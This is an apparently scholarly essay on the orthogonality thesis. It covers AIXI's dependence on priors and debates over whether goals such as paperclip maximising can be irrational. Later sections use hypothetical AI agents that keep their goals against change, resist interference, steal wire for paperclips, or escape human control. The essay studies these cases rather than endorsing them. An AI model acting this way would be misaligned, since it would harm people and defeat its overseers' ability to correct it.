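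Expecting a reversal can even be sensible. In an example from Yudkowsky's essay, someone draws 3 red balls and 6 white ones from an urn. If the urn started with 10 of each colour and the balls don't go back in, 7 of the remaining 11 are red, so the next ball is more likely to be red than white. If each draw instead has the same unknown chance of being red, and every possible chance was equally likely at the start, Laplace's rule puts the probability of red at 4/11. The observer can't determine from the draws alone which calculation to use.

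A prior that always favours more complicated hypotheses would be a less suitable example because, unlike the reversing prior, it cannot cover infinitely many hypotheses. The LessWrong post *What is an anti-Occamian prior* points out that if one hypothesis has a probability of 0.01%, at most 9,999 others can be as likely. Infinitely many hypotheses are more complicated than that one, so all but at most 9,999 of them must be less likely.

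Suppose the machine has worked 98 times in a row. It makes 10 paperclips when it works and none when it jams, while a hand tool always makes one. The reversing agent wants paperclips and gives the machine a 0.01 chance of working. It expects 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 paperclips from the machine, so it uses the hand tool. Given its probabilities, this is the best choice, and backward induction would select it.

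The argument about goals can also be made about priors. Some procedure plans perfectly and stays coherent whatever prior it receives, so no prior requires an error of planning or coherence. Yet few people would conclude that the reversing agent is making no mistake. If a procedure's ability to accept a prior doesn't show that the prior is free of error, the same is true of a goal.

This leaves the three-step argument intact, because that argument assumed reasonable probabilities and changed only U. The objection is to the further claim that an agent with a strange goal makes no mistake at all. By the definition used so far, a bad prior is a formal error, because an observer can identify it without judging the agent's goal. But checking for consistency won't reveal the error, since the reversing agent is consistent. Anyone who criticises this agent's prior already thinks that rationality requires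 more than consistency, and needs to explain why the extra requirements apply only to beliefs.

### How a bad prior ruins AIXI

Even a more general agent, such as AIXI, may not be able to correct a bad prior by learning. AIXI gives some weight to every computable environment, and the weights depend on the choice of programming language. This choice makes a limited difference to an agent that only predicts a computable sequence, because changing the language adds at most a fixed number of wrong predictions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that there is no similar limit for an agent that has to act.

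One of their constructions, the indifference prior, makes AIXI indifferent between all policies. Suppose the agent has two buttons and will live for m steps. In a specially designed language, every program starts with m extra bits, and each bit determines whether the buttons swap effects at one of the steps. Every combination of swaps gets the same weight, so at each step the left button is equally likely to have either effect, whatever it did before. The agent's choices therefore make no difference to what it expects to see, and every policy is optimal. The proof is about rewards, but the same reasoning applies to any utility function that depends only on observations.

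This language is artificial because its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime, and the result fails if the agent lives longer than the language's designer planned. Their second construction, the dogmatic prior, doesn't depend on a fixed lifetime. It starts with any computable policy, such as always running the machine slowly, and adds a hypothesis about what will happen if the agent does anything else.

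- While the agent follows the policy, this hypothesis makes exactly the same predictions as the ordinary mixture.
- If the agent ever departs from the policy, the hypothesis predicts a reward of 0 forever.

The dogmatic prior gives the punishing hypothesis a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, for some small ε. As long as the agent follows the policy, every observation fits both equally well, so the agent's probability for the punishing hypothesis stays at 1/(1 + ε). If 1 is the highest possible value, departing from the policy is worth at most ε/(1 + ε).

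With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that any departure would be punished forever. Suppose running the machine slowly is worth 0.3 and running it fast would really be worth 0.9. The agent values running it fast at less than 0.01, so it runs the machine slowly for as long as that seems to be worth more than 0.01. It never discovers its mistake because it never tries running the machine fast, though its predictions about its own policy can become very accurate.

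A bad prior can severely harm AIXI's performance. If an agent is rewarded for each binary digit it predicts correctly, AIXI with a certain dogmatic prior gets only a third of the digits right, which is worse than guessing at random. Leike and Hutter also consider a measure of intelligence that averages a policy's rewards over all computable environments, with weights that depend on a programming language. AIXI gets the highest score if it uses the same language as the measure, but with a badly chosen language its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. For some choices of the measure's language, doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

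AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property across the class of all computable environments, because for each policy, some environment gives it high reward and gives low reward to its rivals. The guarantee therefore does not set AIXI apart from any other policy. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, because it depends on the choice of language.

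An agent that cares only about its next reward is immune and will predict digits well, since the threat of later punishment doesn't deter it. An agent that explores more, like the limit-computable agent described earlier, also succeeds in the long run, whatever the language. But it must sometimes take actions that it thinks are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Exploring is a planning error by the dogmatic agent's own probabilities, so better planning would not lead it to explore.

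Leike and Hutter want to exclude such languages as unnatural, but they know of no successful definition of a natural one. One suggestion is to require that short programs can translate between the language and some reference language, but choosing the reference language raises the same problem. The philosopher Pruss (2026) adds that we can't simply require the language to match nature's divisions, because discovering them is part of the purpose of inquiry. He still thinks some constraint is necessary, since some languages would defeat inquiry. If he is right, priors have to meet a standard that nobody has managed to state, so the lack of an agreed definition of a reasonable goal is only weak evidence that all goals are equally reasonable.

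### Do beliefs answer to facts in a way that goals do not?

The most common reply to the comparison with priors is Hume's point that beliefs represent the world and desires don't. The reversing agent expects the machine to jam, and its belief turns out to be false when the machine keeps working. But if an agent wants paperclips, no observation could show that its goal was false.

Hume's reply succeeds if there are no facts about what is worth wanting, but whether there are such facts is part of the dispute. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, an online essay, assumes that there are moral facts. It claims that more intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs, including moral ones, and that moral beliefs constrain final goals. It concludes that superintelligent agents are very likely to be moral. Each of these claims is open to challenge, and the step from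 moral beliefs to goals is especially doubtful, since a paperclip maximiser could know what is right without caring. But someone who accepts the claims will say that facts can make a goal correct or mistaken, and Hume's reply gives them no independent reason to think otherwise.

The reply also fits ordinary beliefs better than it fits priors. "The wire is copper" is false if the wire is steel, but a 1% chance of success is compatible with success. To criticise the reversing agent for expecting the next run to jam, we have to say that 1% was unreasonable given the record. Some philosophers judge a way of forming beliefs by how reliably it leads to the truth, and the reversing rule does badly by that standard in a world with regular patterns. A similar standard for goals would need something for goals to get right, and whether any such thing exists is the original question.

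Another reply assumes nothing about moral facts. A bad prior hurts an agent by the standard of its own goal, whatever that goal is. Suppose the machine really has a 99% chance of working. An agent that wants paperclips and follows the reversing rule makes 1 paperclip by hand when it could have expected 9.9 from the machine. An agent that follows the same rule but wants as few paperclips as possible uses the machine because it expects a jam, and makes 9.9 on average instead of 1. Each does worse by 8.9 paperclips because of the same prior. By contrast, an agent that wants paperclips would rarely get more of them by adopting another goal. An agent with almost any goal therefore has a reason to want accurate beliefs, but rarely has a reason to want a different goal.

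This is a real difference, and it explains why a designer who doesn't know what an agent will want should still give it a good prior. But it relies on the true chance of 99%, which the reversing agent doesn't accept. Let P be the agent's prior and Q a proposed replacement, and let π(P) and π(Q) be the policies they lead to. If the agent compares the two by its own probabilities, it finds that

E_P[U | π(P)] ≥ E_P[U | π(Q)]

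because π(P) is the best policy by P. The reasoning is the same as in Gandhi's refusal of the pill, with priors in place of goals. The reversing agent expects a successor that used Laplace's rule to choose the machine and make 0.1 paperclips on average instead of 1. It wants accurate beliefs, and it thinks it already has them.

Arbital concedes that all priors are, by default, equally stable under reflection. Its earlier example of the sky's colour distinguishes goals from most beliefs, because an agent can want to test a belief against a sensor. But updating on evidence doesn't replace the prior, which determines what the agent learns from the evidence. By Good's theorem, the reversing agent should be willing to watch the machine for free, and each successful run will make the agent more confident that the next one will fail.

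An agent that starts out trusting the reversing rule can come to reject it if its prior leaves room for doubt. Suppose the agent gives that rule almost all the weight but allows a one-in-a-million chance that Laplace's rule is correct. After n successes in a row, the evidence favours Laplace's rule by a factor of n!. After ten successes that factor is about 3.6 million, so the agent now considers Laplace's rule more likely. An ordinary paperclip maximiser has no corresponding way to lose its goal, though one of Dewey's value learners can change its estimate of what the goal is.

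The second reply therefore shows that a goal differs from a prior that can correct itself, but not that it differs from a prior that gives Laplace's rule no weight, or from a dogmatic prior whose agent never runs the crucial experiment. Avoiding such priors is good advice, but consistency doesn't require it.

Yudkowsky's response to the problem of priors is that every mind has to examine its methods with the mind it already has. He thinks we should question our ways of reasoning as hard as we can, but he doesn't expect to find an argument that would persuade a mind with no assumptions. On this view, we can call the reversing agent mistaken by our own best standards, even though it will never agree. But then a critic can likewise judge the paperclip maximiser by our best standards for goals, even though no argument would persuade it.

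Yudkowsky also says that the point of examining our reasoning is to win, and an agent with a bad prior will usually fail at whatever it is trying to do. That supports the second reply, but winning presupposes a goal, so we can't use it to judge whether the goal was worth pursuing.

Someone who thinks strange goals involve no error can avoid the inconsistency by saying the same about strange priors. The reversing agent would then have reasoned correctly, and its only problem would be living in a world that didn't suit its prior. But this view implies that someone who expects the sun not to rise, because it always has, reasons as well as an astronomer. People who want to criticise the prior and not the goal need Hume's claim that no facts can make a goal correct or incorrect, or some other argument for treating the two differently.

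### Agents that think 2 + 2 = 5

A critic might ask whether the case for strange goals would also show that an intelligent agent could think 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital accepts that some arguments for the orthogonality thesis have this problem. One could argue that the range of possible minds is so vast that some must want paperclips, but then some must also be bad at arithmetic. One could also argue that every preference has a cause and that a different cause would have produced a different preference, but the same is true of every judgement about sums. Such arguments show at most that some possible mind has a strange goal, and that mind may be weak or defective.

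The argument from general procedures doesn't have this problem. Backward induction takes a utility function and a set of probabilities as inputs, but not the answer to 2 + 2. It uses arithmetic to calculate every expected utility, and its proof depends on ordinary facts about numbers. Under the standard rules of probability, arithmetical truths also have a probability of 1, so a prior that treats 2 + 2 = 5 as likely is incoherent in a way that the reversing prior isn't.

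The error also shows up in the agent's choices. Suppose an agent adds 200 and 200 and gets 500. If it wants paperclips, it will choose two machines that make 200 each over one machine that makes 450, and end up with 50 fewer paperclips. If it wants as few as possible, it will choose the one machine and make 50 more than it had to. An observer can identify this mistake by checking the sum, without judging the agent's goal or prior. False arithmetic is therefore a poor comparison for someone who wants to show that a strange goal is a mistake. An agent with the reversing prior is a better comparison, because it does its sums correctly.

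## Arguments that some goals are irrational in themselves

The argument from general procedures shows that an agent can have a strange goal without making a formal error. Some philosophers answer that a goal can be irrational even when the agent's beliefs, plans and preferences contain no formal errors. Others try to show that an agent without such errors could not keep certain goals, or would not count as an agent while it had those goals.

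### Future-Tuesday indifference

The standard example of an irrational goal, which Bostrom borrowed from Derek Parfit, is that of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, quotes Parfit's description. Once a Tuesday arrives, the man minds that day's pain as much as anyone would, but beforehand he gives it no weight. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday, knowing which will hurt more and that he will be the one in pain. Parfit calls him irrational because the fact that agony will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. If Parfit is right, a goal can be irrational without involving any formal error.

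The philosopher Sharon Street replied in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a paper about what she calls "ideally coherent eccentrics". She asks readers to imagine such people in detail, including Hortense, who fits Parfit's description. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic, but she knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel. To carry out her plan, she has to outwit her Tuesday self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital, but her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plot.

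Suppose the operation causes 9 units of pain on a Tuesday or 1 on a Wednesday, and the hospital charges a small fee to change the date. If Hortense doesn't plan around her later selves, she reasons as follows.

| When she decides | Pain she counts for the next available Tuesday | Pain she counts for Wednesday | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1 | Tuesday |
| Tuesday morning | 9 | 1 | Wednesday |
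| Wednesday morning | 0 | 1 | The following Tuesday |

Hortense pays two fees a week and never has the operation. Her loss resembles the one from circular preferences, so a critic can fault her without judging her goal. Petersen says she seems to change her final goals twice a week, and that no agent who wanted to protect its goals would allow this.

Street's other character, Indy, is coherent. Every Tuesday, because of an odd evolutionary history, he becomes as detached as a Buddhist monk. He still feels pain then, but he doesn't mind it before, during or afterwards, so his indifference no longer looks unreasonable.

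Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, objects that Indy isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. Locked in a dungeon with no calendar, Indy could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. He wants to avoid distress, and pain happens not to distress him on Tuesdays. To test for real indifference, Chappell imagines a machine that can produce any experience. Indy must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, when the machine would also make him believe it was Wednesday so that his detachment didn't protect him. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays. Chappell thinks he would be as irrational as Parfit's man if he chose Tuesday.

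An agent that chooses Tuesday could still be coherent. Its utility function could be minus the total suffering it undergoes on days other than Tuesday, and stay the same whatever day it is. Backward induction would work with this function, and the agent would never pay to reverse its own plans. Chappell's objection, which removes the features that made Street's examples seem reasonable, therefore relies on the intuition that the remaining preference is irrational, not on a formal error.

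*Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007), an earlier post on the same blog, supports the intuition on the grounds that the preference is arbitrary and ad hoc. A commenter asks whether the indifference could be a mere taste, like preferring chocolate to vanilla. The reply is that tastes are not open to rational criticism, but they do give people reasons for their preferences. Someone who likes chocolate more has a good reason to choose chocolate ice cream. Parfit's man has no such reason, because he dislikes Tuesday's agony as much as anyone once it starts.

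### Arbitrary distinctions

To extend this criticism to other goals, we need a test for which distinctions are arbitrary. The obvious test is whether a difference makes a pain any less painful, and a difference in timing does not. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, applies this test to an imaginary man, Proximus, who cares more about the near future just because it is near. Proximus often postpones pains even though he knows this will make them worse.

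Parfit considers this the best objection to Proximus, but warns that it also counts against self-interest. A pain is no less painful because someone else feels it. If it is irrational for Proximus to care when a pain occurs, a selfish person needs some other argument for caring whose pain it is.

By this test, an attitude that almost everyone has is also irrational. Parfit imagines waking up in hospital unable to remember the previous day. Either he had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday, or he will have one hour of it later today. Most people would hope for the ten hours, because the surgery would be over. They would prefer more pain because it is in the past, and few people think that preference irrational. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, finds Parfit persuasive that ultimate aims can be irrational, but less helpful on general criteria for identifying which ones are.

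Even a good test for arbitrariness might not count against a paperclip maximiser. Parfit's man cares about pain except on Tuesdays, whereas a paperclip maximiser values every paperclip equally, whatever the day. Its critic has to argue that the maximiser has a reason to care about something it doesn't care about at all.

Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, says that some goals are irrational in themselves. He contrasts desire-based theories, on which all practical reasons come from an agent's desires or aims, with value-based theories, on which they come from facts about what is worth achieving. He accepts a value-based theory, on which the most important practical reasons are reasons to have certain desires in the first place.

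His later "agony argument" is meant to refute desire-based theories, which he came to call subjectivist. As T. R. Edward sets out the premises, someone who does not care about agony he will feel in the future still has a reason to avoid it. But subjectivism implies that he has no such reason, because on that view people have reason only to satisfy their present desires. The conclusion is that subjectivism is false.

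A subjectivist can answer the agony argument by denying that the agent has a reason to avoid his future agony, which many people find hard to believe, or by denying that subjectivism rules that reason out. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about future reasons or the guise of caring*, takes a version of the second approach, arguing that people often fail to recognise what they care about now, and that they can sometimes be justified in treating their future reasons as if these already had authority. That could explain why a careless young man should save for his old age. It would not give a paperclip maximiser a reason to spare anyone, because the maximiser will never come to care about people. The agony argument doesn't give it such a reason either without a further premise, because the argument concerns the agent's own agony, and a paperclip maximiser may feel none.

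### Internal reasons

In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), Bernard Williams argued that nobody has reasons of the kind Parfit wants. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead to it from motivations the person already has, which include loyalties, projects and emotional habits as well as desires. As Harrison and Craig explain in *Internal and external reasons* (1998), this implies that the fact that justice requires an act gives someone a reason to do it only if that person wants to be just. Similarly, someone has a reason to give the distant future the same importance as the near future only if he or she has a prudent psychology.

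Williams's case depends on a connection between reasons and motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) illustrates it with a couple deciding whether to eat at a restaurant that has onion rings as big as doughnuts but difficult parking nearby. Each fact tends to motivate them to go or to stay away, which is some sign that it is a reason. Suppose a paperclip maximiser learns that its plan will kill people. If no amount of deliberation could make this fact motivate it to stop, Williams would say that the fact gives it no reason to stop.

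A believer in external reasons can reply that an agent's failure to be moved by a reason may be a defect in the agent. Another person's pain gives most people a reason to help, and that reason explains why they help. An agent that can't respond to the reason might still have it, just as a person who can't follow a proof may still have a reason to accept its conclusion. To rule this out, Williams needs an account of sound deliberation that doesn't already include responding to such reasons. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, calls Williams's argument "perplexingly weak" on the standard interpretations, though he thinks they misunderstand it.

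If Williams is right, the missing premise in the defense of strange goals is close to true, at least for agents whose motivations wouldn't lead them to any other goal. But general decision procedures don't independently support his view. They show that an agent could plan perfectly without responding to anyone's suffering, which Parfit can accept. He and Williams disagree about whether the suffering gives that agent a reason.

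### Whether rational agents would converge

Michael Smith accepts much of Williams's view but draws the opposite conclusion. *Why Prefer a System of Desires?* (Hills 2008) summarises Smith as holding that you have reason to do what a fully rational version of you would want you to do. Becoming fully rational, on this view, involves making your desires systematically justifiable, so that they support each other. Reasons then no longer vary with each person's starting desires.

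For example, suppose a woman wants to help the neighbours on her left and right, but not the one across the road. A general desire to help neighbours would explain both desires and lead her to want to help the third neighbour too. The same process would correct Parfit's man, because concern for his whole future is simpler than concern for all of it except Tuesdays.

It is hard to see how a search for unity among desires would correct a paperclip maximiser. Its desires for particular paperclips already fall under one general desire, which makes them more unified than any human's. The search might do more damage to us, since we care about friends, music, justice and football without a single principle that unites them.

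Smith must therefore also claim that systematic desires converge, and do so for good reason, not by coincidence. Hallvard Lillehammer explains that, on Smith's view, there are moral reasons only if desires converge in this way. Lillehammer adds that this requirement is interesting only if we can imagine agents' desires failing to converge. If "fully rational" meant "having the desires that everyone ends up with", convergence would be guaranteed, but we would not learn whether careful thought leads to it. Hills rejects an earlier step in Smith's argument, that rational deliberation has to include making desires systematic.

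If general decision procedures are offered as a refutation of Smith, he can reply that they leave out part of deliberation, since backward induction with a paperclip function never revises that function. A designer could add a stage that revises the utility function to make it more unified before planning begins. This stage would probably leave the paperclip function unchanged, but no theorem shows this, because nobody has defined unity precisely enough.

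In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith also discusses a way to treat goals more like beliefs, taken from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. She held that several mental states have conditions under which they are correct. A belief is correct if it is true, trust is correct if the person trusted is trustworthy, and a desire is correct if its object is desirable. A reason for any such state is evidence that its condition holds. Feeling dizzy has no such condition, so there are no reasons for feeling dizzy in this sense.

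On Thomson's account, wanting paperclips for their own sake is incorrect if they are not desirable, just as expecting a machine to jam is incorrect if it works. Hume, who held that passions represent nothing, would treat basic desires as more like dizziness, which can't be correct or incorrect. Smith finds Thomson's account plausible, but it doesn't settle whether anything is desirable independently of what agents want. If "desirable" means whatever fully rational agents would agree in wanting, the account again depends on such agents converging on the same desires.

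### Korsgaard on means and ends

The critics of strange goals discussed so far accept that agents should at least take the means to their ends. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Christine Korsgaard asks what makes this norm binding and argues that it can't be the only norm of practical reason.

A norm has to be something an agent can violate. Suppose a man says that he wants to get fit but spends every evening on the sofa. If his end is whatever he actually pursues, then his end is to lie on the sofa, and he is taking effective means to it. To say that he is failing, we must distinguish what he is inclined to do from what he has committed himself to. Korsgaard thinks that committing to an end involves judging it worth pursuing. On her view, if nothing makes the end worth pursuing, nothing requires him to take the means. A purely instrumental agent would therefore be unstable,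 because the norm of taking the means to its ends would have no authority unless it also accepted norms about the ends themselves.

According to the philosopher Walden, Korsgaard holds that using practical reason commits us to Kant's Categorical Imperative, which roughly tells us to act only on principles that we could want everyone to follow. This makes her a constitutivist, someone who derives norms from what it is to be an agent. Street denies that practical reason by itself commits anyone to much. Petersen cites Allan Gibbard's counterexample of a thoroughly coherent Caligula whose goal is to maximise suffering. If such an emperor is possible, an agent can consider a goal worth pursuing and still reject morality.

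James Dreier's *Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality* (1997) accepts that the instrumental norm is special, but denies that this helps morality. The norm is special because no added desire can replace the disposition to act on desires. Suppose a woman wants paperclips and knows that she must feed wire into the machine to get them, but wanting paperclips doesn't motivate her to do it. Giving her a second desire, to take the means to her ends, wouldn't help, because feeding in the wire would just be a means to satisfying that desire too.

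Maximisation has to be part of the decision procedure and can't come from the utility function. A designer could give an agent bonus utility for maximising its utility, but the bonus would affect its actions only if the procedure already chose actions with high utility. On Dreier's view, the instrumental norm applies whatever an agent wants, because without it no desire could give anyone a reason. Desires could still give reasons without a norm that forbids wanting paperclips.

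Donald Hubin's *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001) rejects Korsgaard's demand for a foundation. A Humean can say that an agent's basic values give it reasons to act even if nothing justifies those values. Justification has to stop somewhere in every theory, and Korsgaard needs to explain why it can't stop at basic values. She could answer that this only describes what Humeans believe, but then she also needs an argument that her stopping point, the nature of agency, has authority.

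In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), David Enoch argues that even if Korsgaard shows that anything without a certain commitment is not an agent, someone could reply that he is happy to be a "shmagent", which behaves much like an agent but lacks the commitment. A person who moves chess pieces around without trying to checkmate anyone isn't playing chess, but that gives her no reason to start trying unless she has a reason to play chess. Defenders of constitutivism answer that nobody can quit being an agent the way they can quit a game, since even asking whether to be an agent is something an agent does. Enoch replies that being unable to quit a game doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to play it well.

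### Does a working procedure count as an agent?

An agent that uses backward induction with a paperclip function seems to be the purely instrumental agent that Korsgaard calls unstable, yet it works. It also answers part of her argument, the worry raised by the sofa example that an agent's end might be nothing more than what it pursues. A designed agent stores U separately from its actions, so an observer can compare the two and find a mistake. If an arithmetic error makes the program run the machine slowly, the program fails by the standard of its own U.

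Korsgaard can reply that we apply this standard to the machine, which does not itself accept it. A slow clock fails by the clockmaker's standard, but it is not being unreasonable. On this view, the program is not an agent because it has no ends of its own.

This reply protects her from the counterexample and weakens the argument from general procedures, which requires an agent that has a strange goal and makes no error. If the program has no goals in the relevant sense, it is not such an agent. But the reply also limits what she can claim. The program could still turn steel into paperclips, outplan its opponents and resist interference. If it isn't an agent, a theory of agency doesn't imply that it is impossible or unstable.

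Perhaps the program lacks reflection, and a designer could add a step in which it represents its own goal and evaluates whether to endorse it. That step needs a standard. If the standard is U, the paperclip goal passes, while if the designer supplies another standard, the result depends on which one. Korsgaard has to show that every system capable of this reflection must use a standard that rejects the paperclip goal, but the coherent Caligula suggests that an agent could reflect fully on a strange goal and still endorse it.

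### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon use their distinction between general intelligence and skill at finding means to attack the usual argument for existential risk from AI. One premise of that argument is that a superintelligent system would escape human control, and the other is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They say the first premise is about general intelligence, while the second is only about skill at finding means.

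Müller and Cannon consider four ways a defender of the argument that AI poses an existential risk might explain why a generally intelligent agent would still pursue a strange goal. Häggström (2021) answers each in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*.

| Possible explanation | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| The agent can't reflect on its goals | False, because a superintelligent agent can do whatever humans can |
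| It can reflect but won't | Uncertain, and may depend on the design |
| It reflects but never revises its goals | Nearly true, apart from some cases involving other agents |
| It revises its goals but doesn't act on them | False, because an agent's goal is what it acts to achieve |

The argument depends mostly on the third answer, which uses the same reasoning as Gandhi's refusal of the pill. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful agent offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser changes its goal to protecting ecosystems, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximiser refuses. The maximiser accepts, at least if it follows causal or evidential decision theory.

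The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent agent couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that an agent which switched for that reason never had the goal of maximising paperclips, only of making them until it found something worthier. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable paperclip goal, which is part of what the critics doubt. Backward induction supports him without circularity by showing that a fixed goal can direct flawless planning. But it involves no reflection on goals, so it can't show that a goal would survive the kind of reflection Müller and Cannon have in mind.

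Müller and Cannon also object that defenders let a Go-playing AI think that killing all humans would help it win, but not that killing them has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström replies that the AI can consider both thoughts. If "utility" means games of Go won, the second thought is false, because killing everyone would have zero utility if it made no difference to Go. A more intelligent agent should be less likely to believe it. If "negative utility" means less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the AI can know that the thought is true without changing what it does.

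Müller and Cannon could mean something else, that killing everyone is bad in a way that gives any agent a reason not to do it. Häggström accepts that his replies would fail if three disputed claims were all true:

- There is an objectively correct morality.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that discovers it will act on it.

He is sceptical of the combination, but gives it some probability. He also warns that the correct morality might not favour humans. If it required agents to maximise pleasure, a superintelligent agent might turn everything, including us, into whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure per kilogram. So an agent with the correct goal could behave as strangely as a paperclip maximiser.

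Following a suggestion by Armstrong, Häggström pictures an agent's reflection as a path through the space of possible goals. If Bostrom is right, a path can end almost anywhere, whereas if the three claims are true, every path ends at the correct morality. There could also be a moderate number of endpoints, and an agent's starting goal would determine which one it reaches. A procedure with a fixed U never changes its goal, so we can't use it to learn where an agent that did revise its goals would stop.

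### Knowing what is right and acting on it

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an online essay from 2023, defends all three claims for very intelligent agents. According to the essay, a fully rational version of Parfit's man would realise that the day of the week doesn't affect how bad pain is, and would start to care about Tuesdays. Likewise, an agent far more intelligent than any human would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would act accordingly.

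The essay has several arguments that such an agent would learn moral truths. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but they used the general reasoning abilities it gave them to think about ethics. Mathematical truths, like moral ones, can't be observed directly, yet an agent capable of taking over the world would have to learn mathematics. We also wouldn't expect a highly intelligent machine to reject evolution, even though we can imagine a brilliant reasoner who does.

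These arguments concern belief, so they do not show whether the agent would act on what it learned. A commenter on the essay gives the example of a child who doesn't know that stealing causes suffering. Learning this may change the child's behaviour, because the child already cares about other people, but a psychopath can learn the same fact and carry on stealing.

The essay again relies on Parfit's man for this last step. It says that full rationality would remove his indifference, so reason can produce a desire without an earlier desire behind it. But if he is irrational, it follows only that he ought to care. Whether he will care depends on whether he is fully rational in that sense, and intelligence may not make him so. The essay answers that skill at finding means is just one part of general rationality, and that we should no more expect a machine with only that part than one that reasons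 well about everything except black holes. This predicts that the parts of rationality will develop together, which could be true of machines trained in some ways and false of others.

A decision procedure that accepts any utility function U can separate knowledge from motivation. Suppose morality is objective and someone gives a planning program a complete and correct account of it. The program can make 500 paperclips from its own wire or 600 from stolen wire. It assigns a probability of 1 to the claim that stealing is wrong, and it predicts perfectly what its victims will say. If U counts only paperclips, the program steals. If U also subtracts 200 for each wrong act, stealing is worth only 400, so the program uses its own wire. The program holds the same moral belief in both cases, but the belief affects its action only when U depends on whether an act is wrong.

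Universalist moral internalism holds that moral knowledge must move every possible agent. The program is a counterexample unless it doesn't truly understand that stealing is wrong. A defender who says it doesn't can keep the view as a claim about understanding, but the view then no longer predicts that a machine with all the information will behave well.

This doesn't affect more modest views. Smith can say that moral knowledge motivates fully rational agents, and that the stealing program isn't fully rational. A realist who thinks that moral knowledge sometimes fails to motivate people can say that the program knows it is doing wrong and has a decisive reason to stop. The 2023 essay mainly claims that very intelligent systems are likely to become moral, and it objects that imagining one paperclip maximiser doesn't tell us what people will build. That objection is correct, and for the same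 reason one working procedure can't refute the essay's claim about what is likely.

The essay gives the orthogonality thesis about a 50% chance of being true, but one of its calculations is wrong. It gives moral realism an 85% chance, and a 50% chance to an argument that we should act as if realism were true even if it is false. From these it concludes that realism has a 92.5% chance of being true. A reason to act as if something is true doesn't make it more likely, so the figure should stay at 85%.

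### Learning a goal by making it coherent

Petersen tries to argue from intelligence to ethics without assuming that moral beliefs motivate action. He starts from the difficulty of specifying a goal. A designer who says "maximise paperclips" hasn't said whether staples count, or clips too flimsy to use, or clips in a world with no paper left. A goal of any complexity will have such gaps, so the agent has to work out for itself what its final goal is.

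It seems impossible for an agent to correct its own goal, for a reason that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the agent corrects its goal by some further standard, then meeting that standard was already its real goal. If it has no further standard, the change is arbitrary and the agent hasn't learned anything. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard, arguing that it is substantial enough to guide the agent's choices about what counts as a paperclip, but too formal to be a goal itself.

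Petersen accepts that coherence alone may not be enough, since Caligula could be coherent, so he adds a claim about identity. An agent that can copy and rewrite itself will see no sharp line between its future self and a separate descendant that shares its goals, so it will want its plans to fit with those of its successors. It will also see that it is a successor of its designers, who wanted paperclips that people could use. Those designers are connected to other people in similar ways, so the agent ends up looking for a goal that makes everyone's goals as coherent as possible. Petersen thinks this is close to ethical reasoning.

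The argument is weakest where it moves from an agent's successors back to its designers. An agent has a reason to care what its successors want because their actions will affect whether it achieves its goal. Its designers' past intentions don't affect its success in the same way. Humans know that natural selection favoured their desires because those desires led to reproduction, but few people conclude that they should have as many children as possible. One of Dewey's value learners could treat its designers' intentions as evidence about its goal, but it would do so because a designer chose that rule, not because coherence required it.

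Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent agents will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He admits that his argument doesn't cover simple goals. He says we would still be in serious trouble if a designer could specify a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy, shape and size, and if the goal of maximising such objects were enough for a superintelligence. A general procedure that receives a complete utility function also falls outside his argument, because its goal has no gaps to fill.

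### What turns on the word "rational"

Some of this disagreement would disappear if everyone defined "rational" the same way. According to Parfit, economists and other social scientists often define it by how well people fulfil their desires. Someone who accepts a value-based theory can also require reasonable ends, which would make a paperclip maximiser irrational however well it plans.

Parfit also distinguishes being rational, which depends on what an agent believes, from having a reason, which depends on the facts. If a hotel guest falsely believes that the building is on fire, it may be rational for him to jump into the canal, even though he has no reason to. On Parfit's view, an agent that didn't know that people can suffer might therefore be rational to turn them into paperclips, though it would have no good reason to. This defense would not apply to an agent that knew all the relevant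 facts.

The ambiguity causes errors when an argument changes its definition of "rational" halfway through. Someone might argue that a superintelligent machine would not want only paperclips, because it would be extremely rational and no rational agent wants only that. Success at science and strategy is evidence of rationality in the first sense, but the claim about rational agents needs a definition that includes reasonable ends. The opposite argument makes the same mistake if it concludes that a program's goal is beyond rational criticism because the program plans perfectly.

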